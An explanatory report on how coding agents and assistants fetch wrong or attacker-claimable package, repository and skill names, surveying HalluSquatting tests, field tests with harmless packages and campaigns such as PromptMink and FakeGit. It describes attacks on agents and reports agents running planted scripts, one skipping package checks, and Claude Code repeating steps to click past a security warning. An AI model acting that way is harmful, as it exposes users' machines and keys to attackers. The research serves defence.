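Churilov's hallucination rates describe models working from memory, but coding agents can look names up. In experiments from 2025 and 2026, searching removed most wrong names, but whether an agent searched depended on the model, the agent's software and the wording of the request.

### The right project under the wrong owner

A GitHub repository holds a project's files and their history. To clone (download a copy of) a repository, an agent needs both the owner's account name and the repository's name. Users often remember only the repository's name, so the agent has to supply the owner.

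Getting a repository's owner wrong is a different error from getting a package name wrong, because PyPI has one package per name, while any number of GitHub owners can have a repository with the same name. If the model gets only the owner wrong, the project name is still real and matches what the user typed, so comparing the name with the request or measuring edit distance won't catch the error. An attacker can open an account under the wrong owner's name and publish a repository there with the right name. The wrong address may also lead to a stranger's project, which the agent then downloads without any error message.

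Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, call the deliberate use of such errors "HalluSquatting". They ran more than 14,000 tests on models and coding agents. In the first set, they asked six models from 2025, without tools, to print the command for cloning each of 15 repositories, 100 times per model. Ten of the repositories dated from 2025 and were on GitHub's trending list. The other five dated from 2013 to 2018.

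The models named the wrong owner in 92.4% of answers about the recent projects and 0.9% of answers about the old ones. In 53 of the 60 pairings of a model with a recent project, the model never named the right owner. The paper's abstract gives the rate for repositories as "up to 85%", and SecurityWeek's *‘HalluSquatting’ Turns AI Hallucinations Into Botnet Delivery Mechanism* repeats that figure, but the figure matches neither the average nor the maximum in the paper's results.

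Recent projects are hard because a model can't have learned the owner of a repository that appeared after its training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5 always named the right owner for two projects from January and February 2025, and never for seven from April 2025 or later. Age may not explain the whole gap, because the old projects were also far better known, with at least 184,000 stars (users' bookmarks) each, against at most 51,000 for the recent ones. Popularity also makes mistakes more dangerous, because many people ask for a trending project at once and attackers can see which projects are trending. A newer model will probably name these ten owners correctly, but it will have the same problem with projects that become popular after its training.

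Many of the wrong answers were no use to an attacker because they named an existing, unrelated account or contained a placeholder such as "username". But in 27% of answers about recent projects, the owner did not exist, so anyone could have registered the account. Models often reused the project's name as the owner's, which looks official, so an agent shouldn't treat matching names as evidence that a repository is genuine.

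### Whether the agent searches first

Spira and colleagues then gave the ten recent projects to Cursor CLI, a command-line coding agent that can search the web. With GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and two Gemini 3 models, it searched in 59% to 99% of runs and chose a wrong owner in 1.5% to 8% of the runs that produced an address. With Claude Opus 4.5, it made no errors in 155 such runs. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, it searched in only 31% of runs. It chose a wrong owner whenever it didn't search and never when it did, for an overall error rate of 71.5%.

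Google's Gemini CLI, running Gemini 2.5 Flash, searched in about 15% of 500 runs. It gave an address in only 287 of the 500 runs. The paper reports that 82% of those addresses were wrong, so the agent gave a wrong address in 47% of all runs. In 26% of all runs, it named an owner that an attacker could have registered.

Small changes in wording had large effects. Across five projects, Gemini 3 Flash in Cursor CLI searched in 99% of runs when told to "clone" a project, and was wrong in 12%. When asked to "print a shell command to clone" the same projects, it searched in 2% and was wrong in 98%. It may have treated the second request as a writing task, but the same change in wording lowered Sonnet 4.5's error rate from 79% to 50%. None of the nine wordings tested was safe with every model and project.

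The agent's software mattered as much. With Gemini 3 Flash, the January 2026 version of Cursor CLI rarely searched and was wrong in 65% to 75% of runs on one project. The April version, with the same model, searched in 95% of runs when told to clone that project and was wrong in 5.6%.

Across the wording tests, the agent gave the right address in 93.4% of the 939 runs in which it searched and in four of the 442 in which it didn't. The agent decided when to search, so this is not a controlled comparison, but the gap is too large for that choice to explain much of it. Search often failed for one project whose name collides with another's. Gemini searched every time it was told to clone the project but still chose a wrong owner in 55% of runs. The tests didn't include an attacker trying to get a false repository into the search results.

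### Skills with two names

Personal assistants make a similar mistake with agent skills, which are files of instructions that teach an agent how to do a task. OpenClaw, an open-source assistant, installs skills from a marketplace called ClawHub, which listed more than 56,000 of them. Each skill has a display name for people and a unique identifier for software, and the two can differ. When a user asks for a skill by its display name, the assistant has to work out the identifier.

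Spira and colleagues asked OpenClaw, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, to install 14 skills, ten times each. In 127 of the 140 runs (91%), it chose a wrong identifier that an outsider could claim. It did so every time for ten of the skills, which explains the "up to 100%" in the abstract. Four models from Anthropic and OpenAI failed in all 40 runs to install one of ClawHub's most popular skills.

These rates don't apply to skills in general. The researchers picked the 14 skills because their names either contained a word the assistant tended to drop or differed from their identifiers, and they don't report how common such names are on ClawHub. The paper classifies the wrong identifiers as unregistered, but its ethics section says the researchers had registered them, with harmless copies of the real skills. If the copies were already there, the assistant may sometimes have found them through ClawHub's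 search instead of inventing the identifier.

ClawHub's own installation guide caused part of the problem. The assistant loads this file with every request, and the file repeats the word "skill" so often that models seem to treat it as filler and drop it from names. When the researchers gave the guide to six chat models and asked which command an assistant should run to install the popular skill, 48 of 60 answers dropped the word. That fell to 17 of 60 after they replaced "skill" throughout the guide, though Opus 4.6 dropped it every time with either version. In a test with different wording and no guide, the models kept the word but mostly gave other wrong commands. Only one model, which searched the web, reliably found the real skill.

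### Search and documentation for package names

The evidence that tools reduce hallucinated package names is weaker, since it rests partly on Park's ten hand-run tasks. Claude Code and Codex CLI each roughly halved the errors in those tasks. Claude Code could reason at length and search the web, and Codex CLI could test its code and react to failures. A third agent, Cursor, produced the fewest nonexistent names, though Park gives no exact rate for it. It had three added tools, for looking up library documentation, searching the web and breaking a problem into steps. Park describes these tools as checking names against a live index, but none of them is a registry lookup.

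Park attributes the remaining errors to agents borrowing names from another language, as when Cursor listed two npm packages for a Python project, and blending familiar words, as plain models do. But of the 11 missing names in his published examples, eight are libraries that the task told the agent to use, which suggests a simpler cause. The model that wrote the tasks had apparently made these libraries up, and the agents accepted the false request, as the models tested by Dasu and colleagues usually did.

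Counting only nonexistent package names also misses some errors. One task asked for live messaging with "the latest Voila framework", and Cursor listed voila, a real package that turns programming notebooks into web applications.

Reacting to failed installs, as Codex CLI does, helps only while the package name is unregistered. Once an attacker registers the name, the package installs without an error. Park's tests couldn't reveal this weakness.

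Djire and colleagues tested documentation more systematically, on small models rather than agents. Before each question, they gave the model information on five packages retrieved from the registry. The average hallucination rate fell from 29.7% to 18.1%. For Python, Ruby and Rust, it fell in 23 of the 24 combinations of model and language. But for JavaScript it rose in seven of the eight models, in one case from 33.7% to 60.9%. The researchers suspect that their npm index or retrieval settings caused the increase. Because retrieved information can make a model hallucinate more, a developer needs to test a retrieval tool separately for each registry.

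### Wrong names in a project's own files

An agent can also copy a bad name from the project it is working on. In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) told agents to set up Python projects whose instructions contained a planted problem, then checked what the agents had installed. They tested nine combinations of model and agent software, including Claude Code, Codex CLI, Cursor and Copilot CLI, with 10 to 30 runs per problem.

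The agents corrected obvious misspellings in nearly every run. They more often missed plausible variants, such as a two-word name without its hyphen. They did worst when the name was correct but the instructions pointed to an untrusted registry, nearly always installing the package. An agent that checks only names would therefore miss dependency confusion.

These results also depended on the agent software around the model. In a test with an untrusted registry on the same machine, changing only that software cut detection from 10 of 10 runs to 9 of 30. With an external registry, the same kind of change raised detection from 0 of 10 runs to 10 of 10. A model's score in one agent is therefore a poor guide to its behaviour in another. One agent installed a misspelled package and, when asked afterwards whether it had verified the package, gave a full account of the checks it had skipped.

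Text in an agent's rule or skill files can also make the agent hallucinate package names more often. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found this in *Package Hallucination Attacks on Coding Agents through Prompt Injection in Rule Files*, and *Trust Me, Import This* (2026) reports it too.

### From a wrong name to a compromised machine

Spira and colleagues also tested what happens after an agent fetches the wrong thing. They registered the owner name that models most often invented for a sixteenth project, a trending tool for using AirPods with other companies' devices, and published a harmless copy of the project there. On their own test machine, they then added a script that tried to send out dummy passwords.

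| Coding agent | Model | Fetched the false copy | Fetched it and ran the script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Windsurf | SWE-1.5 | 20 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| Cline | KAT-Coder-Pro V1 | 11 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Copilot Chat | GPT-4.1 | 7 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Cursor CLI | Grok Code | 17 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Cursor | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini 2.5 | 10 of 20 | 4 of 20 |

With so few runs, the true rate for Gemini CLI could be from about 8% to 42%. Windsurf, Copilot Chat and Cursor ran the script only after a follow-up request, such as a question about how to run the project. In similar tests with skills, assistants using Claude models always ran the hidden code. GPT-5.4 Codex ran it in four of ten runs, because it read the skill's scripts first and sometimes refused.

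Even these figures are not rates of compromise, because the researchers had already put the false copy in place. In ordinary use, an attack succeeds only if all of the following happen:

1. The user asks for a project or skill by a short name instead of giving its full address.
2. The agent produces a wrong identifier and doesn't correct it by searching.
3. An attacker has already registered that identifier. For recent projects, each model gave an average of about 30 different addresses, and Spira and colleagues estimate that registering the best one would catch 9% to 35% of the wrong ones.
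4. The platform hasn't removed the attacker's copy. The researchers published only harmless copies, so they didn't test GitHub's or ClawHub's scanning.
5. The agent downloads the copy, with the user's approval if its settings require it.
6. The agent runs the code or follows the instructions inside. Cloning a repository only copies files.
7. The code can reach something valuable, such as access keys, and send it out.

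The experiments measured the second, fifth and sixth steps, sometimes under conditions that favoured the attacker. They did not estimate how often the other steps occur, although harmless test packages have been installed inside real companies.

Most of the companies that Spira and colleagues contacted between February and May 2026 treated the problem as outside their own products or bug bounty programmes. GitHub replied that letting people create repositories under available names is expected behaviour. OpenAI, Anthropic, Cursor and OpenClaw judged the reports out of scope or ineligible, and xAI referred the researchers to its safety team. The developers of NanoClaw, an assistant that runs inside an isolated container, said the container is meant to limit this kind of damage. Google filed a bug for its product team, and Cline said it would consider warnings or other safeguards.

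ClawHub's response went furthest, agreeing that wrong identifiers are a supply-chain risk, though it said its automated reviews block malicious releases. It was considering reserving risky names and making assistants check a skill's details before installing it. SecurityWeek reports that the researchers notified affected vendors before publication, but the paper lists Windsurf, which ran the script most often, among the vendors they still planned to notify. Cursor rejected the report in March, but its April version searched far more often than its January version. Spira and colleagues don't say whether their report contributed to the change.

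## Field tests with harmless packages

Spira and colleagues chose the agents, the requests and the machines for their experiments. In a field test, the researcher registers an unclaimed name, publishes a harmless package under it and waits to see who installs it. Installs are evidence that people or programs outside the laboratory request the name. A field test cannot measure an acceptance rate, because an agent that notices the problem and declines to install the package leaves no trace.

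### An empty package called huggingface-cli

For the best-known early test, Bar Lanyado asked several models 2,500 questions about five programming environments, including Python and Node.js, and noted which package names in their answers didn't exist. One recurring name was huggingface-cli, a Hugging Face command that models mistook for a package. According to Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Lanyado published a harmless package under that name in January 2024 and counted 30,000 downloads over the next three months.

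Lanyado also found the mistaken install command in the instructions for GraphTranslator, a research project that Alibaba had published on GitHub. Anyone who followed those instructions would have installed his package without asking a model, so some of the 30,000 downloads may have come this way. A model may have written the instructions, but a person could easily make the same mistake.

The total averages about 330 downloads a day, but a single team can account for many of them. An automated build that starts from a clean machine downloads its packages again on every run, so one team running 50 builds a day would add 4,500 downloads in three months. The test also predates the wide use of coding agents. In early 2024, most programmers who used a model for this kind of help copied the suggested command and ran it themselves, so the downloads are mainly evidence of how far people trusted such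 commands.

### One commit and 237 repositories

Two years later, a field test involved instructions written for agents. In July 2025, Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido began collecting npx commands that named packages nobody had published. Eriksen recounts in *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* that he first searched the files of packages on npm and later searched GitHub, where one missing name, react-codeshift, appeared in more than 200 repositories.

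The name react-codeshift blends two real packages for codemods, which are programs that rewrite source code automatically. Facebook's jscodeshift runs codemods of any kind, and react-codemod, from the team behind the React library, contains codemods for React. Eriksen traced react-codeshift to a single commit (a saved set of changes) in wshobson/agents, a public collection of agent skills. The commit, dated October 17, 2025, added 47 skills written by a language model, with no sign that a person had reviewed them.

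At least two of the skills told agents to run react-codeshift through npx. The commands also included paths to particular conversion scripts inside the package, laid out as they would be in a real codemod tool. The model had invented these paths along with the package, but a reader might take such detail as a sign that the author had used the tool.

Eriksen registered the name on January 14, 2026, 89 days after the commit. By then it was in 237 repositories. About 100 were forks (full copies of a repository made through GitHub) with the skill file still in its original place. One user had copied the file into more than 30 of their own repositories. Someone had translated it into Japanese, and someone else had replaced npx with bunx, an equivalent command that fetches packages from the same registry. The translation and the switch to bunx both required a person or a model to work on the text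 around the command, but nobody corrected the name.

None of the 237 repositories was a major project. Forking a repository copies everything in it, so many of the owners may never have opened or used this skill.

### What one to four downloads a day can prove

npm counted about 74 downloads on the day Eriksen published his empty package, then 4, 1, 3, 1 and 3 over the next five days. Eriksen writes that a newly claimed name normally gets 60 to 100 downloads on its first day, from mirror sites and security scanners, and then none. He concludes that the 12 later downloads came from agents following the skill.

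This depends on how close to zero the normal background is. Suppose automated systems download such packages at random, at an average of one a day. They would produce 12 or more downloads in five days only about once in 180 tries. At an average of two a day, they would do so almost one time in three. Eriksen's baseline is informal and based on experience. A stronger test would register several equally plausible names that appear nowhere, publish identical packages under them on the same day, and compare the download counts.

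Even if the later downloads were real requests, they don't show who made them. A programmer could have read the skill and typed the command. The counts also don't prove that any code ran, because the package contained nothing for npx to run. They may also be lower or higher than the number of machines that used the command. Because npx caches what it downloads, a laptop that runs the command every day may be counted once, while an agent that starts each task in a fresh container downloads the package every time.

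Eriksen describes an agent answering yes to npx's confirmation prompt, but many agents run commands without an interactive terminal and would never see the prompt.

Eriksen's result still gives a sense of scale. If all 12 downloads came from agents, a name that had spread to 237 repositories was drawing fewer than three requests a day. An attacker would have had few victims, though one developer's access keys can be enough to reach a company's systems.

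### Unclaimed names in companies' documentation

The third test looked for unclaimed names in companies' own instructions. An llms.txt file, a format AI researcher Jeremy Howard proposed in September 2024, describes a website's contents for AI systems. According to Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026), the format has a title, a short summary and a list of links with notes. Many sites also publish llms-full.txt, which usually contains the full text of the documentation, including install commands.

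In August 2026, Alon Hertz and colleagues at Pandex, an Israeli startup, reported on such files at 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, large technology companies and Fortune 500 companies, the largest in America by revenue. *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a news report with the main results. The researchers found 8,265 files, of which 120 (1.5%) referred to at least one package or domain that nobody had registered. Each of the 120 was on a different site, so 1.9% of the domains had such a file.

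The missing packages belonged to six registries, including PyPI and npm, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* (2026). The missing domains included expired registrations and abandoned addresses on hosting services such as Vercel and Netlify. An unclaimed domain can be as dangerous as an unclaimed package, because documentation often includes instructions to download an installation script from a website and run it immediately. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* (2026) lists typing and copying errors, renamed or abandoned packages, and documentation that a model hallucinated as possible causes.

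Hertz's team registered a handful of the names and published packages that contacted the team's server when they ran. Within an hour, the server received a message from a machine at a Fortune 500 company. A few dozen more followed, some from other Fortune 500 companies and some from startups. According to the messages, the programs involved in the installs included Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's Hermes agent.

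Accounts of the study give different figures, most of which can be reconciled. Tom's Hardware reports 237 references, which matches the number of Eriksen's repositories only by coincidence. The figure is for individual references instead of files, and it includes mistyped, outdated and relocated names. Tom's Hardware also says the first message arrived after four minutes, which is consistent with the first one from a Fortune 500 company arriving within the hour.

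Sources disagree on the number of files. Tom's Hardware gives 8,565, while TechRadar and the report that Schneier quotes both give 8,265. Those two probably have one origin, because TechRadar credits Ars Technica and closely follows the quoted report's wording. The figures differ by a single digit, which suggests a typing error. With either figure, between 1.4% and 1.5% of the files contained an unclaimed name.

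The 1.9% figure for domains probably doesn't apply to company websites in general. If each site had at most two files, at least two thirds of the domains had at least one, compared with only about 12% in a sample of 300,000 domains cited in Lumar's *llms.txt*. Hertz's team may have started from sites already known to publish the files, or large companies may publish them more often.

### The command in Clerk's documentation

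The clearest example in the study involves Clerk, which sells software for signing users in to websites. Its package @clerk/eslint-plugin contains a command, clerk-next-fix-auth-protection, that finds web application pages that lack a sign-in check and adds one. In early July 2026, Clerk published a page that told developers to install the plugin and, further down, to run `npx clerk-next-fix-auth-protection`.

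This worked for anyone who followed the page in order, because npx found the command inside the installed plugin. But if an agent skipped the first step or ran the command in a different project, npx looked in the registry for a package of that name. Clerk owns every npm name that begins with @clerk/, but this name lacked that prefix and Clerk hadn't registered it, so anyone else could.

The mistake would have been hard to catch by testing the instructions, because Clerk's developers presumably had the plugin installed and the command would always have run correctly on their machines. An agent is more likely to go wrong, because it may search for the fixing tool and retrieve only the passage about it. The tool's purpose would also have helped an attacker, since developers expect it to rewrite the code that controls who can sign in and might not find malicious changes to that code suspicious.

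Someone did register the name. OSV's *MAL-2026-11069* (2026), an entry in a public database of software vulnerabilities, dates from July 24, about a month before the press covered Hertz's study. It describes a package with no working code, whose install scripts sent a web request to an outside address. The entry calls the package a typosquat, but the name exactly matches the command in Clerk's documentation, so a check for small spelling differences would not have flagged it.

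By November 24, Clerk had changed the instruction to `npx --package @clerk/eslint-plugin clerk-next-fix-auth-protection`. The `--package` option specifies which package npx should fetch, and the last word now only selects a command inside it. Clerk explains on the page that the command now always runs from Clerk's own package, and gives equivalent commands for three other package managers. The correction won't change copies of the old page in caches, other people's skill files or models' training data, so agents may keep requesting the old name for years.

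### Which program started the install

Hertz's packages could identify agents because operating systems record which program started each running program, known as its parent. When Claude Code installs a package, for example, it starts a command shell, the shell starts npm, and npm starts the package's script. The script can look up its parent, then its parent's parent, until it reaches Claude Code. If a person had typed the same command in an ordinary terminal, the chain would lead to the terminal program.

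This is much stronger evidence than a download count:

| Evidence | Other possible sources | What a researcher can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| A download | Mirrors, scanners, automated builds | Something requested the file |
| Downloads that continue for days | Automated builds, repeated scans | Something probably has a lasting reason to request the name |
| A message from the package's code | Scanners that run new packages | The code ran on some machine |
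| A message with the parent processes | A person typing commands inside an agent's window | Which program started the install |

The message that arrived after four minutes may have come from a scanner, especially because it came so early. Some scanners routinely install new packages to analyse them. Sophos' *When AI doesn't know the target is real* describes a package that a model published on PyPI during a security test that went wrong. The package was available for about an hour and reached 15 real systems, including a security company's scanner of this type. The parent processes can help rule out a scanner, because a scanner's would not normally include a coding agent.

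A chain of parent processes identifies the agent's software but not the model version. It doesn't show whether the agent chose the package or the user dictated the exact command. It also misses some installs that agents cause. If an agent writes a package name into a project file and a build server installs it an hour later, the chain leads to the build server. If a package relies on install scripts to send its message, as the one under the Clerk command's name did, a machine running npm 12 with default settings sends nothing.

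The messages also can't prove that the agents got the names from llms.txt files. Lumar, which sells website analysis, cites a finding by the search-data company Ahrefs that 97% of 137,000 such files never received a request from an AI bot. Common Crawl found that a plugin had produced two thirds of the files in its archive, so many probably belong to small sites that agents have no reason to consult. Coding agents are more likely to consult software documentation, and their requests may not identify them as bots. But the same commands usually appear on the ordinary documentation pages too, as Clerk's did, so cleaning up only the llms.txt file would leave those pages unchanged.

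### Names that agents copy correctly

An agent that ran Clerk's command copied the name exactly from the documentation of the company that made the tool. The name belonged to a real command, so neither that agent nor an earlier model had invented it. A model did invent the name react-codeshift, but only once, in October 2025, and every agent that later followed the skill copied it.

Hallucination rates such as those reported by Spracklen and colleagues and by Churilov therefore don't measure this risk. A model that never invented a package name would be just as exposed, and one that follows documentation faithfully might be more exposed than one that works from memory. Search may not help either. It corrected most wrong repository owners in Spira and colleagues' tests because the right answer could be found, but here the page an agent would consult contains the mistake.

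Hertz also distinguishes these cases from prompt injection, in remarks that a reader of Schneier's blog quotes from the news report. In a prompt injection, someone plants a malicious instruction, whereas here an honest author writes a harmless instruction on a legitimate site, and it becomes dangerous when someone else claims the name. A filter that looks for hostile text would find nothing wrong with the page, because claiming the name doesn't change the page's text.

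Until someone claims the name, the mistake is also easy to overlook, because the install fails and a capable agent finds another way to finish the task. The user may never hear about the error, and the company that published the instruction probably won't either.

### Running code on strangers' machines

Lanyado and Eriksen published empty packages and relied on the registry's own counts. Hertz's team ran code on other people's computers and had it send information back, which gave the team better evidence but also made the test harder to defend.

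Alex Birsan used a similar method in his 2021 dependency confusion research, but he wrote that every organisation he targeted had permitted security testing, through a public bug bounty programme or a private agreement. A researcher who claims a name from public documentation can't get permission in advance, because anyone who reads the documentation may install the package. Running code on a computer without its owner's permission can be illegal in many countries, even if the code does no damage.

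Leaving the names unclaimed may be worse than running such tests. Anyone could have registered them, and Tom's Hardware reports that the researchers found one already used for real malware. An attacker can't register a name while a researcher holds it. Companies may also ignore a report that an attack is possible in theory, as several did when Spira and colleagues contacted them, but they will find it harder to dismiss a message sent from inside their own network.

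Even so, these tests burden the people whose machines are used. A security team that discovers an unknown package contacting an outside server has to treat it as a break-in until the team can prove otherwise. The package under the Clerk command's name did nothing useful and called an outside address on installation, as either a researcher's test package or an attacker's first probe would. OSV lists it as malicious, and a company that found it on a developer's laptop could not safely assume otherwise. The request also went over an unencrypted connection, so others on the network could have read it.

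Researchers can collect less data from the machines that run their test packages. Process records can include the full text of commands, which sometimes contain passwords or access keys. To detect an agent, a package only needs to compare the names of its parent processes with a short list of known agents and report any match. It could also print a notice with the researcher's name and contact address, which would spare a security team much of the investigation.

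Empty packages avoid most of these problems, but whoever registers one has to keep control of it indefinitely. Eriksen now holds react-codeshift as a placeholder, and the instructions that mention it are still in other people's repositories. If someone took over his npm account, every agent that followed those instructions would fetch whatever that person published. A registry can remove that risk by blocking the name permanently, as PyPI does with the names on its prohibited list.

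## Attacks on record

Field tests show that people and agents install packages under unclaimed names. The danger depends on how often attackers register such names first and whether anyone has been harmed as a result.

### How often anyone registers a hallucinated name

Churilov provides the best estimate of how often people register package names that models hallucinate. The five models he tested hallucinated 2,282 different names in April 2026. By early November, people had registered 25 of them, or 1.1%.

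At least one of the 25 packages contained malware. npm had already replaced it with an empty placeholder, and a public database listed it as malicious. Two others were empty, and the publisher of one described it as a name reservation. Churilov read only the registry entries of the other 22, so some may also be malicious, and others may be legitimate projects whose authors picked an obvious name.

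Churilov had no comparison list of equally plausible names that no model had produced. Developers publish new packages constantly, so honest ones would have taken some of those names too. The 1.1% therefore doesn't show that anyone picked a name because models suggest it.

The models made about 144,000 package mentions, and each hallucinated name appeared 2.8 times on average. If the malicious name was typical, a model working from memory would have produced it roughly once in 52,000 mentions. If all 22 unexamined packages were malicious as well, a model would produce one of the 23 names roughly once in 2,250 mentions. Both rates are lower than the one in 1,000 used in the earlier false-alarm example, so an even larger share of alarms would be false for names that a model recalls from memory. These figures don't cover the separate risk from names in emails, web pages and project files.

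### A list published by accident

On April 29, 2026, Churilov privately sent PyPI's security team and Socket his list of the names that all five models had invented. The next day he added the list to his public code repository by mistake, and it stayed there until November 7. The accident created a natural experiment. If attackers look for such lists, they should have registered the published names more often than similar unpublished ones.

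Churilov settled the method before he checked the registries. He compared the published names with unpublished names that exactly four of the five models had invented, matching them by length and by how often the models had produced them. He found registrations for none of the 87 published names that could be matched and for two of the 101 unpublished ones. Across all the names, the rates were almost the same, at one of 104 published names and 24 of 2,178 unpublished ones.

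This was a weak test, because registrations are rare and the groups were small. Churilov calculates that it could reliably have detected only a very large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10.5%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in registration rates runs from 6.9 percentage points lower for the published names to 2.5 points higher. He writes that this excludes an increase of more than 2.5 points, but it still allows an increase of two points, which would triple a base rate of 1%. In the comparison of all 104 names with all 2,178, the interval extends to an increase of 4.2 points.

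The list may have reached few attackers. People downloaded the archived copy only 20 times, and Churilov knows of one public copy of the repository. Outsiders also could have registered at most 53 of the 104 published names, because PyPI's rules left at most 41 of its names available and Socket judged 12 of the npm names available. The matching didn't take this into account.

The results suggest that attackers weren't systematically collecting names from models during those six months. The names on the list were the most useful ones to an attacker, and anyone could have compiled a similar list for about $1,160, which is what Churilov estimates his own queries cost. Yet someone published a package under only one of the names, and that package contained no code.

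### Names with a malware history

Churilov also found that the models suggest at least 23 names that had hosted malware before he ran his tests. Thirteen are now placeholders on npm, and PyPI has removed the other ten. He doesn't count these among the 2,282 hallucinated names, because a package existed, or may have existed, when the model answered.

An attacker may have chosen an overlapping name because models suggested it, a model may have learned the name from the malicious package or from a warning about it, or both may have arrived independently at an obvious name. Churilov's data can't distinguish between these explanations. An agent that requests one of the npm names today gets a harmless placeholder, but it would have got malware while the package was up. The name of a removed PyPI package remains dangerous only if PyPI allows someone else to take it.

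### unused-imports

The malicious package that writers on slopsquatting cite most often is probably unused-imports. Somebody published it on npm in 2025, and its name is a shortened form of eslint-plugin-unused-imports, an unrelated add-on for the JavaScript checker ESLint. According to OSV's *Malicious code in unused-imports (npm)* (2025), installing unused-imports also installed a second package from a private web server, and that package ran a program to steal access tokens.

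The unused-imports package on npm contained only a harmless script that printed "Hello, world!". It listed a second package by web address instead of by name, so its npm page showed no dependencies. The owner of the server at that address could change the second package's code at any time without publishing anything new on npm.

In October 2025, Koi Security discovered a campaign it called PhantomRaven. It counted 126 malicious packages with more than 86,000 downloads and argued that the attacker had picked names that AI assistants hallucinate, but it shows no model output containing any of the names. Koi also states that some victims installed the packages on an AI's recommendation. Its evidence is that other people's packages listed the malicious ones as dependencies, which doesn't show who or what chose them.

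People could make this mistake without a model. ESLint's settings allow users to leave out the "eslint-plugin-" prefix, so a programmer who sees "unused-imports" in a settings file may try to install the plugin under that name. A model trained on many such files could do the same. Models may well produce this name, but nobody seems to have published a test showing that they did so before the package existed.

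PhantomRaven may not have been an attack either. Misal and Raj (2026), in *The Return of PhantomRaven*, identified 88 more packages from the same operator, published between November 2025 and February 2026. In March 2026 the operator told them that the packages were security research, and that the collected data was meant to prove to organisations that they were vulnerable and to support bug bounty reports.

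Misal and Raj found that the code collected email addresses, network addresses and build-system details, but that no passwords or keys appear to have left anyone's machine. This contradicts OSV and Koi, which say tokens were stolen. They had a copy of the code that unused-imports installed, and 257 of its 259 lines were the same in the later packages, so their finding probably applies to unused-imports too. Misal and Raj still criticised the operator for using more than 50 disposable accounts, collecting far more than a test needs, and giving no sign that the packages were research.

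No report identifies an agent that installed unused-imports. Durnas notes in *What is Slopsquatting?* that the package was still getting 233 downloads a week in early February 2026, more than three months after OSV listed it as malicious. Durnas suggests that the downloads may come from AI recommendations, existing dependencies and outdated documentation, but accepts that nobody can prove why the name was chosen. As with Lanyado's and Eriksen's packages, some downloads may also come from mirrors and scanners.

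### PromptMink

There is better evidence that agents used the packages in the PromptMink campaign, but the names were neither hallucinated nor imitations. *Claude adds malware to crypto agent* (Pezo, 2026) describes how attackers published two layers of packages on npm. The "bait" packages offered functions for cryptocurrency developers and contained no malicious code. They depended on many ordinary packages and on one or more "payload" packages that stole data. When npm removed a payload package in October 2025, the attackers released the same code under another name that day and changed the bait to depend on it. The bait stayed online and kept its reputation. Over seven months, the attackers published more than 300 versions of 60 packages.

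On February 28, 2026, a commit added one of the bait packages, @solana-launchpad/sdk, to an automated cryptocurrency trader called openpaw-graveyard. The commit lists the model Claude Opus as co-author. The bait package installed @validate-sdk/v2, which searched for files that often hold keys and sent them to the attackers. Later versions also gave the attackers remote access to the machine. Pezo also found a January post on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, in which a bot called Zora wrote that it had used the same bait package to create a cryptocurrency.

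In both cases an agent apparently used the package, though neither record shows who selected it. A co-author label shows that Claude helped with the change, but the developer may have specified the package. Pezo writes that the commit gave the attackers access to users' wallets but doesn't report that anyone lost money.

Pezo suspects that the attackers were mainly targeting coding agents. The packages had long descriptions praising how well they worked, and attackers can try out such text on a model before publishing it. This is plausible but unproven. Persuasive descriptions also attract people, and the polished text may not have been a deliberate lure, since the attackers used language models to write much of their material. A test could offer agents the same package with the original description and with a plain one, and compare how often they chose it, but Pezo reports no such test.

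ReversingLabs, the security company where Pezo works, attributes the campaign to Famous Chollima, a group linked to North Korea. It cites the choice of cryptocurrency targets, the use of the hosting service Vercel, the layout of the attackers' servers and overlaps with earlier campaigns. The server layout and the overlaps are stronger evidence than the other two, because many criminals target cryptocurrency and use cheap hosting.

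Some of the payload packages had names resembling popular ones, but the package manager fetched them automatically because the bait package listed them as dependencies. An agent that asked for @solana-launchpad/sdk got that package, and there was no genuine one it should have installed instead, so comparing names would not have exposed the attack.

### FakeGit

FakeGit, a far larger campaign, spread malware through GitHub. Island's *AgentBaiting* (2026) counts about 7,600 malicious repositories under some 6,600 accounts. More than 800 of them posed as agent skills or as MCP servers, which are programs that connect an agent to a service such as Gmail. Their instructions told the reader to download a ZIP file and run the program inside. That program eventually installed StealC, which steals passwords and the session data that keeps users logged in to websites.

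Some of the names were imitations. Mann1988/awesome-claude-skills, which had 63 stars, copied the name of a ComposioHQ collection with more than 67,000. Another account, Naveenkm007, copied the profile of an established developer, Naveenkm07, whose username differs by one digit. Other repositories had descriptive names, such as one that offered agents a connection to Walmart's data. Island doesn't claim that any of the names were hallucinated. However, Spira and colleagues found that agents often get a repository's owner wrong, and the copied collection exploits that weakness.

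The attackers also benefited from directories that list tools for agents. Island found more than 600 listings for the malicious repositories. Some listings reproduced the attackers' instructions along with the download link, so an agent that checked a directory to confirm that a tool was genuine could have found the attackers' text.

Island tested whether assistants would find the repositories without being given a link. Asked for a free skill for writing film-style prompts, Claude Code recommended a legitimate one but offered a malicious one as an alternative and repeated its installation steps, including how to click past a Windows security warning. In other runs, Claude inspected the malicious repository and rejected it. When asked for a free Walmart server, Gemini and ChatGPT both recommended a malicious one as their first choice. No assistant installed anything itself in these examples.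 Island doesn't give the number of runs, so the examples don't show how often assistants accept malicious repositories.

Island also measured more than 14 million downloads from about 200 of the repositories. *FakeGit Malware* (Blake, 2026) points out that this figure counts download events, not infected machines. The average is around 70,000 downloads per repository, which is surprisingly high given that the most popular example on Island's list has 90 stars. Scripts may account for much of the total. The count also doesn't distinguish agents from human developers, whom the campaign targeted first.

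### Cases called slopsquatting without evidence

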